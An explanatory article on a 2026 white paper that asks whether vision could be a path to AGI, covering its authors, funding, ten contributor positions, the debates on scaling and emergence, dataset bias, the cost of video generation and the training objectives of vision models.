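# Visual general intelligence: the 2026 white paper on vision as a path to AGI

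## The white paper, its authors and the terms it uses

Visual general intelligence (VGI) is general intelligence that emerges from visual experience, such as images, video and the geometry of scenes, with text in a secondary role or none at all. Nobody has built such a system. In *Visual General Intelligence*, Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026) ask whether VGI could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The white paper, posted on 26 August 2026, has 21 authors and sets out ten positions. The contributors disagree about how a visual system should learn, what it should remember, whether it needs a body and what language is for.

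AGI usually means AI that can do the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Definitions differ on how wide the range has to be and which people set the standard, and the white paper adopts none of them. This makes it harder to settle whether vision is a path to AGI, since the answer depends partly on the definition. The authors start from language models, which learned to do many tasks nobody had trained them for by predicting the next word of web text, and ask what the visual counterpart might be.

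### From hand-designed features to generated video

Computer vision is the part of AI concerned with getting information out of images. Until about 2012 most recognition systems worked in two stages. In the first, an engineer decided which measurements of an image would matter, called "features", and wrote code to compute them. One such feature was the directions in which brightness changes around a distinctive point. In the second, a fairly simple classifier learned from labelled pictures which combinations of features went with cars and which with pedestrians. The first stage limited these systems, because the classifier could not use anything the engineer had not thought to measure.

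AlexNet removed that stage. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered this neural network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. AlexNet took in raw pixels and learned its own features, layer by layer, by adjusting some 60 million numerical weights to reduce its errors. The winning entry's five best guesses missed the right label on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years most of the field used learned features, though hand-written geometry still does very well in robot mapping.

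AlexNet depended on people to label every training image. Self-supervised learning needs no such labels because the training targets come from the data itself. One method hides patches of an image and trains a network to fill them in. Another trains the network to produce similar lists of numbers for two crops of the same photograph. The filled-in patches are usually not the goal. A network completes a half-hidden bicycle better if it has learned something about wheels and frames, and engineers can reuse what it has learned for other tasks. Without the need for labels, training sets could grow from millions of images to billions.

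This is how vision acquired foundation models. A foundation model is one large model, trained on broad data, that serves many tasks. Shu Kong and Neehar Peri, who organised a 2026 workshop on "open-world" vision, give a fair account of where these models stand in their entry in CVPR's *Workshops*: pretraining on web data has brought unprecedented performance and strong adaptability to new tasks, but the models inherit the biases of their data and can still fail in situations that are truly new or that the data under-represent. (CVPR is the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, one of the field's main annual meetings.)

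In 2021, OpenAI brought language into computer vision on a large scale with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. CLIP has an image encoder *f* and a text encoder *g*, each of which turns its input into a vector. Training pulls the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Because images and texts then share one vector space, anyone can build a classifier by writing down the names of the classes. Given an image *x* and a short description *t* of each class, such as "a photo of a heron", the program picks the class with the highest cosine similarity cos(*f*(*x*), *g*(*t*)), meaning the one whose text vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image's.

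This kind of classification is zero-shot, meaning the model does it from an instruction alone, without training or examples for that task. The subject may still not be new to the model, since training data taken from a large part of the web may include many captioned pictures of herons.

The method is still in use and still improving. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) presents a compact model of this two-encoder type, with 1.2 billion parameters, and compares it with 13 other open-weight encoders on 37 image and video benchmarks. The model came first at retrieving images and videos from text and second at classifying them, behind models 1.7 to 2 times its size. The paper also introduces a zero-shot test of small details in high-resolution pictures. On full images, every model scored within 10 points of chance, which suggests that matching a whole picture to a phrase is a different skill from finding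 a small thing in it.

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images or video, usually through a separately trained visual encoder, and produces text about them. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns them into vectors. Another component converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes words and patches together. Zhuang Liu, one of the white paper's contributors, evidently has this arrangement in mind when he complains that many AI systems still treat vision mostly as an attachment to language.

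To test how much separate training of the vision encoder matters, Xu (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained a set of models from scratch on the same data and compared them at equal total compute. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did about as well as a pretrained one. Removing the encoder hurt visual understanding, even when the language model gained as many parameters as the encoder had contained. So these systems seem to need some components reserved for vision, but those components don't have to be pretrained. I would not read this as support for vision-first intelligence, because every design Xu tested is still centred on the language model.

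The other line of development is generative models, which produce data such as text, images or video. Most current image and video generators are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding noise to real pictures and teaching a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. Video generators do the same for many frames at once, and the frames have to be consistent with one another. OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in early 2024 and has since discontinued it, apparently because it cost too much to run. Google announced its own, Veo 3, in May 2025.

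By late 2026, a generator's output no longer has to be a finished clip. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) describe a Google DeepMind system that generates a world with sound in real time while a user interacts with it. Researchers have also applied generators to the field's older tasks. Vision Banana, which Google demonstrated at CVPR in June 2026, treats perception as image generation, so it answers a question about a picture by generating another picture. According to Google Research's *Google at CVPR 2026*, it reached state-of-the-art results on a range of 2D and 3D benchmarks. A white paper on general intelligence from vision would have seemed odd in 2012, but it makes more sense now that one model covers tasks that used to need several.

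### Who wrote it, and who paid

The 21 authors work at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the University of Oxford, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions. The first author, Hirokatsu Kataoka, was also the contact for Visual General Intelligence, the workshop behind the paper. The workshop took place in Denver on 3 June 2026, twelve weeks before the paper came out. The CVPR programme lists it as a full-day workshop under foundation models, one of well over a hundred workshops that year.

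In their acknowledgements, Kataoka and colleagues credit the talks and discussions at the workshop with helping to motivate the paper. They thank five workshop contributors: Matt Deitke, Alexei Efros, Kristen Grauman, Alex Kendall and Andrea Vedaldi. None of the five is among the paper's 21 authors. The ten positions are therefore a selection from a somewhat larger conversation, not a survey of the field.

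The authors acknowledge only Japanese public funding. AIST's researchers did the work under FRONTia, a national programme to develop a domestic multimodal foundation model for robots and "physical AI", and the Japan Science and Technology Agency gave a further grant. According to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), FRONTia has two tracks, with Noetra Corp., founded by SoftBank and other firms, leading development and AIST leading the exploratory side.

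The ministry announced 387.3 billion yen in aid for the Noetra-led model at the end of June 2026, according to the news report *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. That figure is for building a national model and doesn't show what the white paper cost. The paper's acknowledgements give no amounts. The aid helps explain why robots come up so often in a paper with "visual" in its title, although several contributors had already been working on robots for years.

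### Why "DeepMind argues" is wrong

Only one of the white paper's 21 authors, Robert Geirhos, has Google DeepMind as an affiliation. People often present it as a DeepMind paper, which is an easy mistake because DeepMind includes it on its publications page, with all 21 names and the date of 26 August. Google's part in the workshop was just as small. Google Research published a list of its staff's roles at the conference, including the workshops they helped to organise, and the only role it gives for this workshop is "Speaker: Robert Geirhos".

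A research lab's publications page lists papers its staff have co-written, and a listing there does not make a paper the lab's official view. DeepMind also publishes its thinking about AGI through the DeepMind Institute, whose introductory essay carries the names of Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis.

Some of the confusion may come from a September 2025 paper in which a group of DeepMind researchers, including Geirhos, argued that video models such as Veo 3 could become for visual tasks what large language models are for text. The Decoder's *Deepmind says video models for visual tasks could become what LLMs are* rightly credits them with that view. In the white paper, it is one of ten positions, and other contributors dispute parts of it.

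The term "visual general intelligence" also causes some confusion because the company viso.ai was using it eleven months before the 2026 white paper, in a September 2025 white paper about AI vision for business. The company's blog post *Why VGI is an Essential Proof Point of AGI* ties the idea to "zero downtime and zero harm". The two white papers share the term and an interest in AGI but are otherwise unrelated.

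### What the authors claim

Kataoka and colleagues are open about how little they claim. In the abstract, they say that they will examine "whether" visual intelligence may provide a pathway toward AGI, and that they do not aim to give a single definition of visual intelligence. In the conclusion, they choose not to combine the different positions into one forecast. They write that it may be premature to ask whether VGI has already become a path to general intelligence, and that a nearer milestone is to find out whether intelligence can emerge from visual experience at all. They judge that existing systems show important components of visual intelligence but have not yet combined them into a general system that keeps adapting.

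The contributors all reject the idea that VGI is just a more accurate image recogniser or a visual encoder attached to a language model, but their definitions otherwise differ. For Kataoka's group, a system has visual intelligence if it can learn how the world works by looking at it, and can then use what it has learned to predict, imagine, fill in what it cannot see and take on unfamiliar tasks. David Fouhey, who works with solar physicists and evolutionary biologists, asks for understanding of visual data at human level or better, without an unreasonable amount of supervision for each task. A system could plausibly meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

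The table gives each position in a line.

| Holder | Position |
|---|---|
| Robert Geirhos | Generative video models will become the foundation models of vision. |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Creativity should be a central test: output that is coherent, structurally diverse, original and useful. |
| Yuki M. Asano | A visual system should keep learning on its own from what it sees, and not stay fixed after its initial training. |
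| Deva Ramanan and co-authors | Visual intelligence will be generative and computationally efficient, and will combine vision with touch, sound and the sense of one's own body. |
| David Fouhey | Visual intelligence should support scientific discovery from scarce, specialised observations, with checks against physics and other instruments. |
| Andrew J. Davison | Machines need a lasting, adaptable representation of the space around them, running in real time on efficient hardware. |
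| Yilun Du | Visual intelligence is embodied: a system must act, explore and adapt through a body. |
| Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu | Vision should recover the physical structure behind an image, in a form that supports editing, simulation, verification and action. |
| Zhuang Liu | A system built around vision should learn when to look, where to look and how much detail it needs. |
| Hirokatsu Kataoka and co-authors | Prediction, generation and reconstruction together may lead from visual experience to general intelligence. |

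The ten answers address different questions, so they disagree less than they seem to. Geirhos predicts which kind of model will win. Raghunathan proposes a test that a model of any design might pass. Fouhey focuses mostly on what visual intelligence would be useful for, and Davison on how to store and compute it on a wearable device. These four views are compatible with each other.

Other pairs of views conflict. A video generator whose weights never change after training could do everything Geirhos predicts and still not meet Asano's definition of VGI. Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu would want to know whether the same generator represents mass or friction internally, and convincing footage of a falling cup would not satisfy them. Du's central test is whether a robot can perceive, reason and act reliably in the physical world, whereas a program with no body that finds something new in images of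 the Sun would go a long way towards what Fouhey wants. The contributors also disagree about human vision as a benchmark. Liu treats it as an extremely strong baseline that machines have yet to match, while Kataoka's group sees no reason why it should be the upper limit.

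## The argument that what worked for language could work for vision

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is an early example of what next-word prediction can produce. Given a few examples in its input, it could do some addition and unscramble some words. Picking up a new task this way, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Kataoka and colleagues stress that GPT-3 did this without images, sound or a body. They see it as a clue about vision because it shows that a simple objective and a great deal of experience can produce unexpected abilities.

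The white paper never sets the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Predicting the next word, at large enough scale, gave language models broad abilities that nobody had trained one by one.
2. Images and video contain dense structure, and people have never put much of it into words.
3. Animals have had eyes for about half a billion years, while language is recent, so vision may be a more basic part of intelligence.
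4. A model that learns from visual data at large enough scale may therefore develop general abilities too.

An argument by analogy from language to vision can fail even if its premises are true, because the two may differ in the respect that matters. Kataoka and colleagues accept that the success of language models does not simply carry over to vision. Robert Geirhos is more confident, and sees no reason why video models wouldn't improve with size and with larger, more diverse datasets, as language models have. He is probably right, but a model could get much better at video and still be far from doing the range of things people can do.

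### The bitter lesson

Much of this confidence in scale goes back to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that in the long run, general methods that improve with more computation beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge. Computer vision was one of his examples, and AlexNet's victory over hand-designed features fits his argument well.

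The essay is about how to build a system, though, and says little about what to train it on. Someone could accept all of it and still prefer to train on text, because the same amount of computing might produce more ability there. The white paper's contributors also draw different lessons from it. Geirhos concludes that the field should scale up video generators. Andrew Davison expects future chips to have many small cores, each with its own memory, and thinks the algorithms that best fit those chips will win.

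Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu have to answer the essay's objection because they want models to represent objects, joints and materials explicitly. Researchers have mostly put such structure in by hand, and hand-built parts don't improve as data and computing grow. They reply that the problem is how researchers obtain the structure, not the structure itself. That seems fair, but they still need a system that learns such structure and keeps getting better at it with scale.

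### Did the abilities of language models appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Wei, Tay and colleagues added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of 57 topics from mathematics to law, models with about 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives a starker example, in which accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

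In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the model succeeds with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises in equal steps from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump on a graph. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, scores improved much more smoothly with model size.

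Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that small models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed flat. But they also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Berti and colleagues object to the partial-credit measure, which counts how many symbols need changing. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 needs only one change to reach 9724, although it is wrong by 7,000.

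Later work, which Berti and colleagues review, has not settled the matter:

- Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and found that on some tests, performance stayed near chance until the training loss (a measure of prediction error) fell below a threshold. The jump remained when they used continuous scores.
- Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the breakthrough, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, so a graph with one run per size could show a jump or a gentle slope depending on luck.
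- Sun and Wang compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve showed a sharp jump.

Some of the suddenness therefore comes from scoring, and some from fitting a curve to only a handful of models, but some jumps seem to remain under better measurement. This doesn't undermine the argument for vision, which depends on broad abilities coming from a simple objective. GPT-3's abilities were just as broad whether they arrived suddenly or gradually.

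Whether abilities appear suddenly affects how to interpret a model's failures. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about three times as many parameters. An enthusiast for video models could cite this case whenever a model fails and say that the next one will be big enough. That argument is hard to refute unless researchers also track continuous scores, which should start to move before the ability appears if progress is gradual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends tracking such scores, separating easy cases from hard ones, varying the prompts and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump.

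These checks matter especially for vision. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer's group made abilities appear to emerge in vision networks through the design of the experiment. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) calls the first Sora in many ways "the GPT‑1 moment for video" and credits scaling with the emergence of object permanence, meaning that objects continue to exist when hidden. OpenAI was describing its own product at a launch. Object permanence is also easy to judge as present or absent, and such scoring can make a gradual gain look sudden.

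### What the age of vision can show about machines

Camera-type and compound eyes date from the Cambrian period, and researchers have long discussed whether vision drove major changes in how species interacted. Language and writing are far more recent. From this, Kataoka and colleagues cautiously infer that vision may be a foundation of intelligence and not just a sensor.

Crows and octopuses solve problems without words, so intelligent behaviour doesn't require them. But many species have had eyes for a very long time, and few have become anything like generally intelligent, so sight can't be sufficient. The clever species also had bodies to act with, other senses, and nervous systems already shaped by natural selection, whereas a new neural network usually starts from random weights.

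Vision may be hard to reproduce in machines because it evolved so long ago. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1980s that the skills evolution has refined for longest feel effortless to people and are the hardest to engineer. Zhuang Liu makes a related point to explain why progress in language looks more striking than progress in vision. Human language ability varies a lot and depends on education, whereas almost everyone sees very well with little conscious effort, so a machine that sees moderately well does not seem impressive.

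GPT-3 is the best reason not to rely on the order in which abilities evolved. It acquired broad abilities from text alone, so machines evidently don't have to follow that order. The fact that vision evolved before language makes a vision-first system worth trying, but it hardly makes success more likely.

### Words are ready-made units and pixels are not

The premise about unspoken structure is much stronger. Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu give the examples of how a particular stroller folds, how dough responds to a rolling pin, and how a rose opens and then collapses over a few weeks. Video of these things contains the information whether or not anyone has described it. Yuki Asano adds that depth, motion, containment and contact exist before anyone names them. This is hard to deny, but a model still has to find the structure, and text makes that far easier than video does.

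Liu's explanation is that language models start from a compressed record of human experience. Long before anyone trained one, people had divided experience into words, phrases and sentences, and had chosen what was worth mentioning. Language models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so they build on that work. Nobody has done this work for video. A pixel is too small to mean anything, and the square patches that vision models use, which Liu calls "engineering conveniences", may contain half an eye and some wallpaper.

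Computer vision has larger units, such as the box that a detector draws around a car or the outline that separates it from the road. Liu finds them useful but far less expressive than words. A box can't express that the car is about to pull out, or that it belongs to a neighbour. He also doesn't want researchers to design a fixed visual vocabulary, because the right unit depends on the task. Someone crossing the road needs to know where the car is, while a mechanic may need to see one bolt.

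A short clip gives an idea of the difference in volume. At 720p, each frame has 1,280 × 720 = 921,600 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values. Eight seconds at 24 frames a second makes 192 frames, so the clip contains:

921,600 × 3 × 192 = 530,841,600 colour values

A sentence such as "A woman in a red coat drops her keys on the steps, picks them up and goes inside" takes about 20 tokens. That is over 26 million colour values for every token.

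The raw ratio is misleading because video is so redundant. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and most of one frame reappears in the next, shifted slightly or not at all. The clip would take up 531 megabytes at one byte per value, but only 2.5 megabytes if streamed at 2.5 megabits a second, a typical rate for 720p. The 20 tokens take up about 40 bytes if each comes from a vocabulary of about 50,000. That brings the ratio to about 60,000 to one, and much of the remaining video data describes the grain of the stone steps and the exact folds of the coat.

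Even this smaller figure doesn't measure how much harder it is to learn from video. The sentence is short partly because its reader already knows what keys are and why people pick them up. The clip shows how keys bounce, which the sentence leaves out. Most of the clip's extra detail is useless for most purposes, but a model can't identify in advance which details will matter.

Liu guesses that, in some settings, visual intelligence may take 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective compute and data processing as language pretraining before useful abstractions appear. Effective compute usually counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so not all of the increase would have to come from chips. Liu offers no calculation for the estimate. It is still an important concession from a self-described believer in scaling, because it means that the approach that worked for language could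 also be right for vision but remain unaffordable for years.

### More images or more varied images

Contributors to the white paper disagree about whether vision needs more data. Deva Ramanan argues that "data diversity, and not scale, is the crucial driver for learning". A million copies of one picture would teach a model no more than one copy would. He thinks people collect huge datasets because that is the easiest way to get variety, and that they wouldn't need the scale if they could select data well enough. He says he doesn't know how to select it. His best suggestion is reinforcement learning, in which a system gathers its own data as it learns by trial and error.

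David Fouhey says that adding data is probably the most effective way to improve computer vision, and that it has worked on more problems than researchers expected. But some sciences can't get more data. For example, biologists who study how climate change has altered animals' bodies can't go back to 1970 and collect more specimens. Liu expects scale to work if the data are diverse, but he warns that a very large dataset can still be narrow.

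He has evidence for the warning. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros invented "Name That Dataset", a game in which a program guesses which research dataset a picture came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, no program could beat chance. Liu and He repeated the game in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with three collections meant to be broad: YFCC (100 million images from Flickr), CC (12 million from across the internet) and DataComp (a billion from a general crawl of the web). After training on a million images from each collection, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and 20 machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%.

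As a control, Liu and He split one dataset at random into three. The network could memorise small training sets from the split but did no better than chance on new images, so the differences between the original datasets are real. They also trained models on each of six datasets and tested them on all six, and each model did best on images from its own source. A training set of the same size, drawn equally from all six, gave the best average result. This is the most direct support for Ramanan, since variety helped while the number of images stayed fixed. It does not show that a small, well-chosen dataset could replace a large one.

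The features the network used to tell the datasets apart are less clear. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed one kind of information after another and retrained the classifier each time. It still did well with only the outlines of objects, and even with only written captions. They describe YFCC as leaning towards outdoor scenes with people and DataComp towards digital graphics.

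Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think that most of the effect comes from traces of resizing rather than from image content. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint traces. When they gave the trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned about 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. They also trained networks on the resizing traces alone, and these did better than networks trained on the actual photographs. When they grouped images by content, using a vision model that had not been trained on the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only a little better than chance.

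| What the test used | Correct source | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 84.7% | Liu and He |
| Images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% | Liu and He |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% | Zeng and colleagues |
| One-sentence captions | 63.8% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Residue from resizing | 88–89% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |
| Grouping by content, without dataset labels | 47.0% | Saleknia and Sabokrou |

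The 84.7% therefore overstates how much the datasets differ in what they show. But Saleknia and Sabokrou probably go too far in the other direction. Captions carry no traces of resizing, at least not directly, yet captions alone gave almost twice the chance score. Grouping by content is also a weak test of whether datasets differ. If one dataset were 60% landscapes and another 20%, a program that sorted pictures into landscapes and portraits would put pictures from both datasets in each group, even though their contents differed greatly. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves find real differences in what remains, with more people and indoor scenes in CC, more product-style pictures in DataComp and more outdoor views in YFCC.

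The resizing traces count against the premise about dense structure, because some of the many regularities in visual data come from cameras and file formats. A network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% in Liu and He's game, far above the human average, very possibly by picking up such traces. Fouhey has met the same problem in solar physics. The Sun has real cycles of five minutes and eleven years, but researchers have also found spurious ones of 160 minutes and 24 hours, and in his experience models reproduce both kinds.

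Generators inherit these biases too. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each dataset, and a classifier could tell which generator had made a picture 77.6% of the time. All of these experiments used still images. Video collections may well have the same weakness, but confirming that would require separate tests.

Berti and colleagues describe a related experiment on text, in which Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of fact-filled biographies into a large body of web pages. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. If video models behave the same way, adding more ordinary footage could make rare events harder to learn.

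### The cost of video and the end of Sora

Ramanan also worries about cost. He cites Sora, saying the current understanding is that OpenAI discontinued it because generating videos cost too much. News reports mostly support this. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, about six months after launching the Sora app, and its own page lists the product as unavailable as of 26 April. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, says Sora consumed too much compute. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of wider cuts to server-intensive "side projects".

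Cost was one reason the app closed, but it might have survived if its audience had been growing. Although it had once topped Apple's App Store chart, its downloads kept falling, according to a Chinese report, 腾讯科技's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*.

OpenAI's closure of Sora is weak evidence about whether large video models can become intelligent. OpenAI had limited servers and decided to use them for something else. Its rivals xAI and Google carried on with video, and The Information's headline refers to a plan to bring Sora back. TecStudio's *OpenAI encerra Sora enquanto Kling avança em plano de IPO* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Kuaishou has increased revenue from its video generator Kling and is preparing a possible Hong Kong listing for it.

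Ramanan thinks that only a few leading labs can afford serious work on video generation and that universities may already be shut out. If this route needs 1,000 times more effective compute, as Liu guesses, even fewer labs could pursue it. Ramanan would like to cut the cost by bringing back older ideas, such as 3D models of the scene and a memory that doesn't grow with the length of the video. He also suggests making long videos at low resolution and low frame rates.

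Reducing the eight-second clip to 640 × 360 pixels and six frames a second would cut it from 531 million colour values to 33 million, a sixteenth of the original. But a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimetres high, so the fall would appear in only two or three frames instead of nine or ten.

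## Training by prediction, generation and reconstruction

What a model learns from a clip depends on its training objective, which specifies the input, what the model has to predict and which errors count against it. The loss is a single number that sums up those errors. The white paper's contributors prefer different objectives, and part of their disagreement is about what the loss should include.

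### Predicting the next frame or token

Autoregressive prediction is the closest visual counterpart to GPT-3's training. The model receives the start of a sequence and predicts what follows. In the simplest version, it takes a few frames of video and predicts the next one. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixel values.

Training a model to predict pixels by minimizing squared error produces blur. Suppose a white ball on a black background is equally likely to bounce left or right. A pixel on the left-hand path will be either 255 (white) or 0 (black), and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is 127.5. The model therefore draws two grey balls, although the real outcome is always one white ball.

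Predicting tokens avoids the problem, because the model gives a probability to each possibility instead of averaging them. A separate network first converts each frame into a grid of visual tokens, chosen from a fixed list of, say, 8,192. The main model then goes through the tokens in order, with the loss

*L* = − Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the actual token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it given all the earlier tokens. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gave the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits, while one that assigns equal probability to all 8,192 tokens has a loss of 13. The model can put half its probability on each direction of the bounce, and sampling from those probabilities produces one ball.

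### Recovering the noise added to a clip

Diffusion models start from a damaged clip. King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026), in *Gen4U*, describe the method for Google's Veo 3. An encoder compresses the clip into a smaller array of numbers, *z*₀. The training program then picks a noise level *t*, draws random noise ε and mixes the two:

*z*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *z*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ is close to 1 for a nearly clean clip and close to 0 for almost pure noise. At 0.25, the mixture is 0.5 times the clip plus 0.87 times the noise. The model *f* receives this mixture, the noise level and some context *c*, such as a caption, and has to work out which noise went in:

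*L* = average of ‖ε − *f*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²

The loss is the squared distance between the real noise and the model's prediction of it. Subtracting a good prediction from the mixture leaves a good estimate of the clip. A single estimate made from heavy noise is a blurry average, but a generator removes the noise in many small steps. The early steps determine which way the ball goes, and the later ones fill in the detail.

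Some newer models, including the open-weight Wan 2.2, use a variant called flow matching. The mixture is (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *t*ε, and the model predicts the difference ε − *z*₀.

### Working out cameras and depth

Reconstruction means recovering something the image doesn't show directly. It includes sharpening a blurred photograph, but Kataoka's group considers 3D reconstruction especially important. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a network trained to do in one pass what older software does by repeated geometric optimisation. Two of the network's creators, Jianyuan Wang and Christian Rupprecht, also co-wrote the white paper.

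VGGT takes from one to a few hundred images of a scene. For each image it outputs:

- nine numbers for the camera: four for its rotation, three for its position and two for its field of view
- a depth map, giving the distance to whatever appears at each pixel
- a point map, giving each pixel's position in 3D relative to the first camera
- features for following a point from one image to another

The loss adds up the errors in all four:

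*L* = *L*(camera) + *L*(depth) + *L*(points) + 0.05 · *L*(tracking)

The depth term also teaches the network to judge its own reliability. In the 2026 successor, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VGGT-Ω*, describe, the penalty at each pixel is essentially

*c* · |*e*| − α · log *c*

where *e* is the error in depth, *c* is a confidence value that the network outputs and α is a constant. (The full formula also gives more weight to nearby surfaces and compares how depth changes between neighbouring pixels.) A low *c* makes a mistake cheaper, but it also makes the second term larger, so the network can't save anything by being unsure everywhere. The best value is *c* = α/|*e*|, so the network should double its confidence where it expects half the error.

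VGGT scored 85.3 out of 100 for camera positions on a set of property videos it hadn't trained on, and took 0.2 seconds. The best method that relied on optimisation scored 78.9 and took about 10 seconds. Traditional geometry was still useful, though, because adding a round of optimisation to VGGT's output raised its score to 93.5.

VGGT-Ω handles moving scenes, which VGGT mostly did not. Its results also support the case for scale, with 3D error falling from 0.275 to 0.073 as the training set grew from about 2,000 sequences to 2 million.

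However, both networks learned mainly from correct camera parameters and depths supplied by depth sensors, computer graphics and older reconstruction software. VGGT-Ω was also trained on 18 million unlabelled videos, learning to match a slowly updated copy of itself when the frames were recoloured, rotated or reordered. In the paper's test, switching a tenth of the training steps to this method reduced the error only from 0.073 to 0.070. A system whose intelligence came from visual experience would have to learn much more from unlabelled video.

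### Predicting features instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. Meta's researchers later applied it to video in V-JEPA. The training program hides several blocks of a clip, and the model predicts learned features of each block rather than its pixels.

Englert and Dubbelman (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, set out the steps. An encoder turns the visible part of the clip into features. From these and the location of hidden block *k*, a predictor produces a guess, *ŷ*ₖ. A second encoder processes the whole clip, and its features for that block are the target, *y*ₖ. For *K* hidden blocks the loss is

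*L* = (1/*K*) Σₖ ‖*ŷ*ₖ − *y*ₖ‖₁

which is the average, over the blocks, of the absolute differences between guessed and target features.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides parts of the picture in the same way but predicts their colours. If the hidden part is a tree in the wind, every misplaced leaf adds to the MAE's training error. A JEPA model predicts features instead, so its error stays small if its encoder gives similar features to any arrangement of leaves. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) describes this ability to ignore unpredictable detail as the benefit of predicting features.

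Because the model helps to produce its own targets, it could reach zero loss without learning anything if both encoders gave every clip identical features. To prevent this "collapse", developers set the second encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's instead of training them directly. This usually works, although *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) warns that JEPA models can still collapse.

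DINO, another family of models from Meta, also uses a slowly changing second network, called the teacher. The teacher sorts one view of an image into learned groups, and a student network learns to predict the result from a different view. DINOv2 adds a task in which some image patches are hidden.

### Shortcuts in classifiers and generators

Geirhos prefers generation because it is harder. Neural networks tend to learn the easiest solution that reduces the loss, which researchers call a shortcut. A classifier can get "elephant" right by detecting grey, leathery skin, or "cow" by detecting grass. A generator has to produce the cow as well as the grass, with the right shape, lighting and shadows. He favours video because a still image is a special case of video.

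In a 2019 experiment, Geirhos and his colleagues made pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two animals, they went by shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, went by shape only 22% of the time. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of various paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures went by shape 81% of the time. Changing the training data had removed much of the network's reliance on texture, even though its objective was still classification.

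Generators do very well on the same pictures. In 2023, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos used image generators as classifiers by adding noise to a picture and checking which label most helped the generator remove it. Google's Imagen went by shape 99% of the time. But when they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures with diffusion-style noise, it went by shape about 78% of the time. Noise wipes out fine texture before it wipes out outlines, so much of Imagen's advantage may come from the noise rather than from learning to generate.

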